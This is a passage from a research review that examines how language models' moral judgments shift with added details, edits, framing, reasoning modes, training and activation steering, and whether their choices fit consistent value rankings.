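Sauter and Schirmer then ranked the 20 dilemmas by how much each detail shifted people's judgments, ranked them again for each model, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the results for seven models. Its second column shows how often each model fell into the same category as people (breaking the rule, keeping it, or undecided) when no detail was added.

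| Model | Same verdict without the detail | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
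| Average of all 22 | 43% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether it shifted where they did. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model built on Mistral 7B, agreed with people on only 7 of the 20 originals, but its shifts had the highest correlation with people's in the study, 0.61 for emotion. GPT-4.1 agreed on 10, and its shifts in response to consequences had a slight negative correlation with people's.

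Twenty dilemmas are too few for firm conclusions about any one model. If a model's shifts were unrelated to people's, its correlation would still fall above 0.45 or below −0.45 about one time in 20. Only 6 of the 66 correlations are that far from zero, but all 6 are positive, and so are 48 of the 66 overall. This suggests a weak match between models and people, but all 66 correlations use the same human answers, so a chance quirk in those answers could raise many of the correlations at once.

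The human shifts are also noisy. About 33 people answered each version of a dilemma, so the shift on a single dilemma has a typical error of about 11 percentage points. The published effect sizes imply that people's shifts varied between dilemmas by about 11 points for consequences, 15 for emotion and 16 for relationships. For consequences, chance alone could account for all of that variation, which leaves no clear human pattern for a model to match. For emotion and relationships, roughly half the variance would reflect real differences between dilemmas, so even a model with exactly the human pattern would typically show a correlation of only about 0.7. The low correlations are therefore evidence against a close match on emotion and relationships in most of the models, but they are very weak evidence about consequences.

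Some mismatches were clear without a correlation. In a dilemma about banning a controversial social media user, mentioning the harm that a ban would prevent shifted people moderately but completely reversed some models' choices, a shift of 1.0. In another dilemma, where soldiers have orders to stand down while civilians are in danger, all three details had a large effect on people and almost none on the models. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training models to follow instructions led them to give the order too much weight, though they did not test this.

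Different starting points may explain some of the mismatch. A detail usually has the most effect when a respondent is nearly undecided, and most models initially favored the rule more strongly than people did. A model could give family the same weight as people do and still shift on different dilemmas, because it was undecided about different ones. Comparing shifts in log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, would reduce this problem.

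### Small edits that change the meaning

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios. They took this as a sign that models could stand in for people in some studies. In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024), Harding and colleagues replied that human subjects are indispensable in various ways.

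A correlation of 0.95 means that the model's ratings rose and fell closely with people's across scenarios. The ratings could still have been unequal, and they might no longer agree after a scenario changed. A high correlation is also easy to reach when every act is clearly good or clearly bad.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed the meaning of 30 of the 464 scenarios with small edits. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the originals or the edited versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

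On the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. But people's average ratings of those 30 scenarios were all below −1.9 or above 2.3, so a rater who gave every good act +4 and every bad act −4 would also have reached 0.99.

On the edited versions, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The table shows average ratings before and after six of the edits.

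| Original act | Edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbour | neighbour → mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | shame → shave | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | wrongfully → rightfully | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win | taking a shortcut → running on the course | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
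| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner | owner → key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 scenarios, the edits changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. People's average crossed from ethical to unethical, or the reverse, in eight scenarios, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. In the published averages for each scenario, how far GPT-4o-mini moved toward the opposite verdict correlated at only about 0.1 with how far people did, so the model did not simply show a weaker version of the human pattern.

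The other two models were more responsive. Llama's ratings changed by 1.18 points on average and Centaur's by 1.25, a little over half as much as people's. Centaur's extra training on human responses therefore made almost no difference.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the beard and the prisoners fit that view, since changing a letter or a word reversed the act but barely changed the rating. But another small edit, making the traps for rats instead of stray cats, raised its rating by 2.4 points. Similarity of text therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the models' behaviour.

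### Odd sentences and older models

One could object that the edited sentences are too strange to be a fair test. Few people have thought about whether it is wrong to shut an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and a model might treat "mosquito" as a mistake and rate the sentence the writer probably meant. To prevent this, the instructions told both people and models that some behaviours would seem bizarre, that surprising words were not errors, and that they should assume the act really happened.

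The objection also doesn't apply to the more ordinary edits, such as running on the course in a marathon or campaigning to free people who were rightly convicted. GPT-4o-mini rated the first as unethical as cheating and the second as ethical as campaigning to free the innocent. However, the edits did make people disagree more. In the campaign example, the standard deviation of people's ratings rose from 2.19 to 2.93 on the nine-point scale, so some of the movement in the human averages may come from confusion or from different readings of the same sentence.

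The age of the models is a more serious limitation. All four date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even then. Larger or newer models may interpret such sentences more accurately, and Llama's larger shifts make this plausible. The result needs repeating on current models before anyone applies it to them.

But newer models don't necessarily resemble people more. GPT-5.1, one of the newest models Sauter and Schirmer tested, shifted by only 4 to 5 points on average, and its shifts had almost no relation to people's. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large study which found that training models to be useful assistants also makes them worse at mimicking people, and that this effect has grown with each generation.

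### Similar judgments, different motives

A model can also match people's moral verdicts while attributing different motives to the person being judged. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) tested this with a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never happened. The doctor either says nothing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a national newspaper. People and models rated the doctor's moral character and possible motives from 1 to 6. The human ratings came from two earlier samples, of 125 and 742 people. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

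In the smaller human sample, people rated the doctor's character 1.23 points higher when the doctor reported the fraud than when the doctor stayed silent. All five models also rated the doctor who reported it higher, by 0.62 to 2.61 points. Both people and models attributed a stronger sense of duty to that doctor.

People's and models' ratings of the other motives shifted differently. Reporting the fraud barely changed how much people thought the doctor wanted to help others (−0.01), but it raised every model's rating of that motive by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Although people admired the whistleblower, they also suspected more hostility toward the colleague, by 0.66 points, while the models' ratings of hostility changed by between −0.38 and +0.49.

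People who saw more hostility in the doctor tended to rate the doctor's character lower, but this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. This part of the result is less secure because the models gave the top rating so often that their ratings varied little. Gemini, for example, gave the highest possible rating on every duty question when the doctor reported the fraud to the hospital or the regulator. The ratings also don't show that people or models judged the doctor's character by first judging the motives.

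The average character ratings from Llama 3.1 8B correlated with people's at 0.92 across the four versions of the story, yet the model rated the doctor who went to the newspaper almost the same as the doctor who stayed silent (4.08 and 4.09). The correlation is misleading because it compares only four averages, so a model can miss one of the story's main contrasts and still score above 0.9. Wu and Dreher also describe a 2025 study by Grizzard and colleagues in which a model's average ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's but differed from the human averages on most scenarios.

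These results come from a single story, and in other stories models might attribute motives more as people do. Still, the results make matching verdicts weaker evidence of learned sensitivity. A model that attributes no hostility to a whistleblower may well respond differently from people to a new detail that suggests a grudge.

### Changing what is at stake

Models sometimes change their answers, as people do, when the meaning of a dilemma changes. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* includes four versions of a dilemma about a hospital director whose son has COVID-19, with human answers from an earlier study of Iranian bilinguals. In the first version, taking the son off a ventilator would kill him but save five other patients. About 55% of people accepted this, as did ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet. In the second, the five would survive anyway but with painful lung inflammation, and most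 people and both models rejected taking the son off the ventilator.

In the other two versions, the choice is whether to move the son to a better hospital, which would save him but infect nurses there. When the infection would not kill the nurses, most people and ChatGPT agreed to the move, while Claude refused, citing public health. When the nurses had medical conditions and could die, both models refused, but 47% of people still agreed.

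ChatGPT sided with the majority in all four versions and Claude in three. This is weak evidence that the models respond to what is at stake. Four yes/no answers could match the majority by chance, and a single answer can't show whether a model's answers would be as divided as people's were on the last version. The answers came from the models' websites, with no control over the settings.

Newer versions of the models made some different choices, which is another reason for caution. ChatGPT 5 agreed with ChatGPT 4 on 82.4% of the choices, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Sonnet 3.5 on 70.6%, which would fit 14 and 12 matches out of 17. The order of the options seems to have changed along with the model, so it isn't clear which caused the disagreements.

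### Too sensitive to format, too insensitive to meaning

Llama 3.1 70B responded to changes in labels and responded less than people did to changes in meaning. It switched its choice in 37% of the self-driving-car dilemmas when Oh and Demberg swapped only the labels. When Schröder and colleagues changed what an act was, its ratings moved only about half as far as people's. If the model had learned to shift where people shift, it would be expected to respond little to the labels and about as much as people to the change in meaning.

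The two tests differ in ways that exaggerate the contrast. The model may have been nearly undecided on many of the car dilemmas, whereas Schröder and colleagues started from acts that were clearly right or wrong, and ratings of such acts are harder to change. A fairer experiment would take one set of dilemmas, change the labels in one condition and the facts in another, and give every version to both models and people.

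Reversed questions combine the two problems. When Himmelreich reversed the lever question, GPT-4o-mini usually kept answering "yes". As with the mosquito, its answer matched the wording, most of which stayed the same, even though the meaning changed.

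## Where the effects arise: training, reasoning and internal activations

To find out where these effects come from, experimenters can keep the dilemmas fixed and change the model. They can test it before and after post-training, turn its reasoning on and off, or alter its internal activations as it produces an answer.

### Before and after post-training

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which was trained on people's responses in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not.

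All three versions started from Llama 3.1's training on human text. If the chat version had simply inherited its biases from that text, the base model should have shown them too. This suggests that post-training created the biases or greatly strengthened them. Extra training doesn't always have this effect, since Centaur was also trained further, but on choices people had made.

The base model's result is compatible with learned sensitivity, since people showed neither bias in the everyday dilemmas. But a base model could also appear unbiased because it is bad at answering questions. Both biases are differences between choice probabilities, and those differences are zero if the model answers "yes" half the time regardless of the question. The comparison is informative only if the base model's answers depend on the dilemma. This objection is weaker for Centaur, whose ratings of clearly good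 and clearly bad acts closely followed people's in the experiment with the elevator and the mosquito.

Maximilian Maier, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that the biases came from training the model toward what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. He added that rating a model's answers is not enough to detect such biases. This may be because a rater usually sees only one version of a question. "No" can look like sensible caution both when one user asks whether to leave a meeting and when another asks whether to stay. A rater who sees only one of these answers can't notice the contradiction or mark it down.

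The paper's abstract makes a weaker claim than Maier does, saying only that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbots. The caution is justified because post-training has several parts, including example answers, ratings and safety training, and the comparison doesn't show which of them matters. An experimenter could find out by testing copies of an open model saved after each part.

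Llama 3.1 is also only one family of models, and other companies' methods may have different effects. GPT-4o-mini leaned toward "yes" on the lever question, and GPT-5.6-Luna tended to agree with whatever a question proposed. Differences in post-training could explain why the models answer differently, but so could differences in training text. Outsiders can't separate the two without the base versions of those models.

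Comparing older and newer releases also fails to isolate the effect of post-training. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from most companies favoured the moral rule more strongly than older ones, and that newer proprietary models responded less to added details. Saim and Jiang found that emotion had less effect on the larger models they tested. Post-training could explain the results of both studies, but so could model size or training text. All 22 of Sauter and Schirmer's models had been through post-training.

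### Turning reasoning on and off

Reasoning is easier to isolate, because users can turn it on or off in many models, or at least adjust it, without changing the model. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to five models in an instant mode and a thinking mode, with three runs of each. Ten of the scenarios were phrased in two ways to check whether each model gave both versions the same verdict.

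| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that differed between modes | Same verdict on both phrasings, instant | Same verdict on both phrasings, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

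Ten pairs are too few to establish Madur's claim that all five models are highly robust to paraphrase. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, small edits to Reddit stories changed about 7.5% of verdicts. A model with that flip rate would still have a 46% chance of giving matching verdicts within every one of the ten pairs.

The results also provide no evidence that reasoning makes verdicts more consistent. Across the five models, the phrasing changed the verdict in 2 of 50 pairs without reasoning and 4 of 50 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reasoning made little difference to consistency on the Reddit dilemmas either. It may still affect which verdict a model gives. In Himmelreich's test, only the reasoning models ever endorsed the push when the prompt described the case.

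Some of the differences between modes are probably random. Even within one mode, a model's three runs disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Taking the majority verdict, as Madur did, reduces this variation but doesn't remove it.

The amount of reasoning also varied widely. Claude averaged only 33 tokens, about a sentence or two, so its stable verdicts are weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning. Gemini's instant mode still allowed minimal reasoning, which may have made its two modes more alike.

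Reasoning seemed to bring the models closer together on difficult cases. In instant mode (without reasoning), at least one model disagreed with the others on 21 scenarios. On these scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed in instant mode, and 6.7 agreed with reasoning. Madur cautions that this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

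Another reason to doubt that reasoning increased agreement is that Madur chose the 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed on them in instant mode. Some of that disagreement was probably chance, so agreement would tend to rise in a second test even if reasoning had no effect. Agreement across all 100 scenarios was almost the same in both modes (0.78 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), as one would expect if the rise on the disputed scenarios came mostly from how they were chosen.

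Reasoning changed the ethical theory (such as utilitarianism) that a model named as the basis for its verdict more often than it changed the verdict. The named theory changed in 9% to 19% of scenarios. It would have changed more often than the verdict anyway, because the models had six theories to choose from but only two verdicts, and they often named a different theory when Madur repeated the same prompt. The difference therefore may not mean that the stated theory has little influence on the verdict.

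### Rewarding better arguments

Training a model to argue better might make its verdicts steadier, even if reasoning alone doesn't. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* on Gemma-4 4B, a small open model from Google. They collected 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could fulfil both conflicting duties.

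For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders and chose the better one. If the choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The training rewarded the arguments that did best in these comparisons and used no outside judgments of which verdicts were right.

The table compares the original model with the trained one. The last column gives the original model's results when its prompt included four examples chosen to show the desired kind of answer.

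| Measure | Original | Trained | Original with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Cleared both parties to a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Accepted the assumptions in a user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

Training more than halved the rate at which swapping the options changed the verdict. Some of this drop may come from less random variation rather than a weaker order effect, because a model that favors one verdict more strongly varies less from run to run.

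The improvement was also limited to verdicts. When the same model judged pairs of arguments written by people, the order of the arguments changed its choice in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before.

The trained model's style changed a great deal. It used "must" and "should" more often and words such as "because" and "though" less often. This happened under all five ethical theories, which suggests it had learned a way of writing rather than a particular moral outlook.

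De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that a model can become more consistent without judging better. The evidence supports this, since the trained model cleared both parties about as often as before and scored 3.1 points lower on the fables. It is less clear that training made the model's judgment worse. The drop on the fables was small, and picking a fable's intended moral is a different skill from judging a dilemma. The rise in accepting users' assumptions was also small, though there was still a rise when a larger model scored the same answers. The researchers trained each version only once, but two variants of the method gave similar results on the order test.

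The four examples reduced order flips even further without any training. Even randomly chosen examples cut the rate to 4.3%. A model that passes an order test may therefore have picked up a habit of answering decisively, so its consistency is weak evidence of a stable moral view.

### Finding and adding a direction

Researchers study what happens inside a model when its verdict shifts by examining its activations, the numbers it computes for each token in a prompt. Each layer of the model updates these numbers, and the model uses the final ones to predict the next token.

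Sauter and Schirmer looked for a pattern in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that corresponds to the effect of an added detail. They gave the model each dilemma twice, once with a detail, such as the hostages being "your family", and once without it. At one layer in the middle or later part of the model, they recorded the activations for the last token of each prompt and subtracted one set from the other. This mostly cancels out what the two prompts have in common, leaving the effect of the detail.

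They did this with 106 dilemmas for each kind of detail and took a weighted average of the differences. Each dilemma was weighted by how much the detail raised the probability that the model would break the moral rule, with a weight of zero if the detail lowered it. For example, if the detail raised the probability by 30 percentage points in one dilemma and by 10 in another, and lowered it by 5 in a third, the weights would be 0.30, 0.10 and 0, and the first dilemma would have three-quarters of the total weight. The resulting average, called a direction, specifies how much to change each activation.

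Sauter and Schirmer added the direction to the model's activations while the model processed a new dilemma. They replaced the original activations h with h + αs, where s is the direction, and rescaled the result to keep the overall size of the activations the same. The strength, α, ranged from −5 to 5. Positive values should strengthen the effect of a detail, and negative values should weaken it.

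This worked on 32 dilemmas that they had not used to find the directions. Raising α above zero made the details push the model further toward breaking the rule. When they lowered α to −5, the average shift fell past zero, so the model was less likely to break the rule with the detail than it normally was without it.

Steering lowered the model's scores by 1 to 3 percentage points on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics. Sauter and Schirmer also tried instructing the model to emphasise or ignore a kind of detail. Steering strengthened the effect of all three kinds of detail more than the instructions did, but the instructions reduced the effect of consequences more.

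They describe the result as control over the model's sensitivity to context. But if steering only removed the effect of a detail, the shift should stop at zero. It fell below zero, which suggests that the direction also contains a general push toward breaking the rule, so subtracting it favours keeping the rule whether or not the detail matters. The weighting makes this likely, because it gives the most influence to the dilemmas where the model moved furthest toward breaking the rule. In the main experiment, they steered only the version with the detail. Steering both versions equally and measuring the gap between them would test sensitivity more directly.

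A direction that carries over to new dilemmas still suggests that the shifts have a common internal cause, rather than coming from unrelated quirks in the wording of each dilemma. If the direction generally pushes the model toward breaking rules, the model must somehow represent internally which option breaks one.

Neither finding shows that the model holds a moral view. Researchers have used the same technique to change how positive a model's writing sounds and how often it refuses requests, and few people would call those directions convictions. A model can also represent the fact that an option breaks a promise without giving promises consistent weight in its judgments. The experiment used one small model, so other models may not have similar directions.

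### Steering against framing effects

Steering can also target framing effects. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built 24,070 scenarios covering moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They rewrote each in up to three ways: using terms that favoured a particular value, such as security; stressing the short-term effects of one option and the long-term effects of the other; and describing one option more vividly. The rewrites usually disfavoured the option the model had originally chosen.

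They tested small versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 and compared the rewrites with plain paraphrases. They then applied VALIGN, a method meant to make a model rely on its own values. The table gives average flip rates across the three models.

| Rewrite | Plain paraphrase | Rewrite | Rewrite with VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours a value | 20% | 41% | 26% |
| Stresses short or long term | 20% | 30% | 17% |
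| More vivid | 15% | 13% | 10% |

Only the first two rewrites changed more verdicts than paraphrasing did. On the moral dilemmas alone, the value rewrites changed 33% to 43% of verdicts, depending on the model, while paraphrases changed 12% to 14%. The other rewrites changed about as many verdicts on the dilemmas as paraphrasing did, except that stressing the short or long term changed 26% of Qwen's.

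Some of the rewrites seem to change the facts, although Hwang and colleagues say that they preserve them. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". Someone who reads only the second description has less reason to remove the post. Saying that an option will help this week instead of in the long run can also change what readers expect it to achieve. Some of these flips may therefore be reasonable responses to different information.

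VALIGN, a method from Hwang and colleagues, needs no further training. They first ask the model what values it uses to make decisions and record its activations, which gives a "value" direction. They then find four directions in which the activations change most when time or vividness is stressed. When the model judges a scenario, they use a system prompt to tell it to step back from the presentation and rely on its core values. They also add the value direction to the activations and remove the other four.

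With VALIGN, the overall flip rate fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen. Much of this reduction may come from the instruction. In a separate test, a general system-prompt instruction to rely on values cut the rate by 7.8 points in Llama, 0.9 in Mistral and 10.3 in Qwen. That is about half of VALIGN's effect in Llama and nearly all of it in Qwen.

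Telling the models to evaluate the scenario objectively raised all three flip rates above 50%, about the rate expected from random choices. Hwang and colleagues note that such prompts often change a model's answers to the original scenario as well, so the instruction itself may have caused many of these flips. Asking for reasoning first also raised the flip rates, but the models had at most 150 tokens in which to reason and answer.

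The value direction also had a narrower effect than the method's name suggests. When Hwang and colleagues left it out, Llama's flip rate on the value rewrites rose from 12.8% to 28.7%, but its rates on the other two types of rewrite hardly changed. The direction comes from the model's answer to one general question, so its success on the value rewrites doesn't show that the model has a stable set of values.

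VALIGN may work partly by making the models' initial choices firmer, without making them much less sensitive to the rewrites. When the rewrites stressed the short or long term, Llama's flip rate fell by more than half, from 30.2% to 13.3%, but the average change in its choice probabilities fell by only 7%. This could happen if the model started further from an even split, so that a similar change in probability reversed its verdict less often. With the value rewrites, however, the average change in Llama's probabilities fell by almost half.

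A model that becomes more decided may also respond less to details that should matter. With VALIGN, rewrites that stressed time changed fewer verdicts on average than plain paraphrases did without VALIGN. That is an improvement if the rewrites leave the facts unchanged, but a model that ignored the difference between help this week and help years from now would be a worse adviser.

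## Whether a model's choices fit any ranking of values

A model whose answers vary from run to run could still base each answer on a ranking of values. It might have a single stable ranking and sometimes misapply it, as a person who values honesty above loyalty may occasionally lie to protect a friend. Or it might have several rankings and use different ones on different runs. Experimenters can look for the pattern either would produce in the choice probabilities without knowing how the model reaches its answers.

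A model's moral judgments fit a ranking only if they are transitive, meaning that whenever the model judges act A worse than act B and B worse than C, it also judges A worse than C. If it judges C worse than A instead, the judgments go in a circle, and no ranking of the three acts fits them all.

### Three tests for a ranking

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson and colleagues tested language models' choices against three mathematical models. The weak utility model assumes a single ranking, applied with some errors, and requires the choice between every pair of acts to agree with that ranking at least half the time. The high certainty model raises this threshold to 90%. The random utility model assumes many rankings, one of which is drawn for each answer, so the probability of judging A worse than B is the share of draws that rank A as worse.

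Suppose a language model judges A worse than B in 90% of runs, B worse than C in 90%, and A worse than C in 60%. These choices fit the weak utility model with the ranking A, B, C from worst to best. They don't fit the high certainty model, which would require the language model to judge A worse than C in at least 90% of runs.

They also don't fit a random utility model. Only 10% of the draws put B above A, and only 10% put C above B. At least 80% of the draws therefore rank A above B and B above C, which puts A above C, but the observed rate for A over C is only 60%. In general, the sum of the first two probabilities minus the third can't exceed 1, and here 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2.

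Choices can also fit random utility but not weak utility. Suppose that in ten runs a model uses the worst-to-best ranking A, B, C four times and the rankings B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A twice each. It then judges A worse than B in six runs, B worse than C in six, and C worse than A in six. The majority answers form a cycle even though every run follows a consistent ranking. Majority votes in an electorate can form the same cycle, so a model that has learned how people's opinions divide could produce this pattern without having a ranking of its own.

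### Sixty sets of choices

Wasson and colleagues drew seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the values people care about. The principles are authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. For each one, they used one-sentence descriptions of violations at six levels of severity. The most severe violations include a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and a man stopping his wife from leaving home (liberty).

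Each prompt presented two violations as "Situation 1" and "Situation 2" and asked which was morally worse. Seven principles make 21 pairs. Each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both presentation orders, producing 12 sets of 21 choices.

The researchers read the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the first token of its answer. They report that an identical prompt always returns identical values, so any difference between the two orders comes from the order itself. But the method works only with reasoning turned off, and models sometimes reach a different verdict when they can elaborate first. It also excluded Claude, which doesn't provide these probabilities.

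The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets fitted each mathematical model. The last column shows how many of the six severity levels gave the same ranking, or the same violations of transitivity, in both orders.

| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility | Same in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 of 6 |
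| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

The paper concludes that most sets had weak or unstable rankings. But the choices were far from random. The majority answers to 21 pairs can form 2,097,152 patterns, of which only 5,040 (0.24%) are consistent with a ranking. A model answering at random would therefore almost never fit even weak utility.

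The sets that failed also came close to fitting a ranking. Each set contains 35 groups of three principles, and one circular group is enough to fail it. According to the published list of violations, 39 of the 2,100 groups were circular, or about 2%, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. GPT-5.2 failed twice, both times on the same three principles at the same severity level.

A model with an almost perfectly steady ranking can also easily fail the random utility test. If it judges A worse than B 99% of the time, B worse than C 99% of the time and A worse than C 95% of the time, then 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 = 1.03, which is above the limit of 1. At least two of the eight sets that met the 90% standard failed random utility. The low score is therefore good evidence that the models don't simply draw a complete ranking for each answer, but weaker evidence that they have no ranking.

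### What reversing the order changed

Presentation order is a more serious problem for the idea of a stable ranking. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In two of the other four, only the violation stayed the same. The remaining two, both from GPT-5.2, gave the same complete ranking in both orders.

This is a strict standard, because a single changed choice can alter a ranking of seven principles. If reversing the order changed only 5% of choices at random, about two-thirds of the rankings would change. GPT-5.2's other changes were similarly small, swapping one or two pairs of neighbouring principles.

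Some of the other models' rankings almost reversed when the order of the options changed. At the fourth level of severity, Grok ranked physical care as the worst violation in one order and second from last in the other. Its two rankings differ on 18 of the 21 pairs, which means that it favoured the same position both times in those pairs. Llama 4 did this on 20 of 21 pairs at the fifth level. Yet both models fitted weak utility in both orders.

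A model can produce an orderly ranking without responding much to what the situations describe. Suppose an experimenter has a list of seven acts and always shows the one higher on the list as Situation 1. A model that always answers "1" will reproduce the list as a transitive ranking, and will reverse it when the positions are swapped. Transitivity in one presentation order is therefore weak evidence of moral priorities, and GPT-5.2's stability across both orders is much better evidence.

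Changes in ranking between severity levels are easier to defend. GPT-5.2 ranked the sanctity violation worst at the third level, where a woman has intimate relations with a recently deceased loved one. It ranked the sanctity violation last or second from last at the sixth level, where a man in a gay bar offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink. A person with steady values could easily do the same, because the choices are between particular acts, and some violations of a principle are much worse than others.

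The acts also differed in severity within each level. Human raters had judged the physical-care violation worse than the loyalty violation at every level, so a model that ranks physical care above loyalty may just be ranking the acts by how bad they are.

### What averaging did to the same choices

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, the results looked much more orderly. The averages for every model except Llama 4 fitted both weak and random utility, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's averages fitted random utility even though none of its 12 individual sets did.

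For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual rankings. The paper says the same of GPT-5.2, but in its published rankings, GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth severity level, in both orders.

Averaging sets of choice probabilities makes random utility easier to satisfy. The average of sets that satisfy it always does too, and the average of sets that don't may also satisfy it, partly because averaging conflicting choices pulls probabilities toward 50%. Three probabilities between one-third and two-thirds can't break the rule for three acts, because the total is at most 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which the rule allows.

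Llama 4's choices became less orderly when averaged. Each individual set had about one circular group of three, but the average had 11 out of 35, more than coin tosses would typically produce. This is probably because many of its choices in the two orders cancelled out, leaving probabilities so close to 50% that very small differences decided which option came out ahead.

### Averages that hide disagreement

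In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) averaged models' answers over different forms of the same question. They gave 28 models 687 scenarios with a clear answer and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. They asked about each scenario in three ways, with the options in both orders, and weighted all six forms equally. They point out that this weighting is the analyst's choice and that a different one could change the result.

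A model that averages 50% may be undecided about the dilemma, or it may have a definite answer that depends on how the question is asked. In the first case, it might choose each action half the time in all six forms. In the second, it might always choose the first action in three forms and always the second in the other three. Scherrer and colleagues distinguish these cases by measuring the average uncertainty within a form and the consistency between forms. Both measures would be 1, the maximum, for the first model and 0 for the second.

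On the clear scenarios, three small OpenAI models gave confident answers that changed with the form of the question. On the ambiguous ones, most models were uncertain, but GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and a few others typically favoured one action by about 80% to 20%. An average that far from even is better evidence of a preference, because position alone can't produce it when each action appears equally often in each position.

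Another approach is to keep only the consistent answers. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) asked 20 models about 1,730 dilemmas, each in four forms, in *Right vs. Right*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same action in 96.1% of dilemmas when only the order of the options changed, but in 82.7% across all four forms. To measure which values the models preferred, Yuan and colleagues dropped nine less consistent models and used only the dilemmas where a model's four answers agreed. The remaining models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time and mercy over justice 68% of the time.

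This avoids blending contradictory answers, but it also removes the hard cases. For the least consistent model included, fewer than half of the dilemmas remained. The 93% therefore describes models' preferences only when their answers are settled, and does not measure how often that happens.

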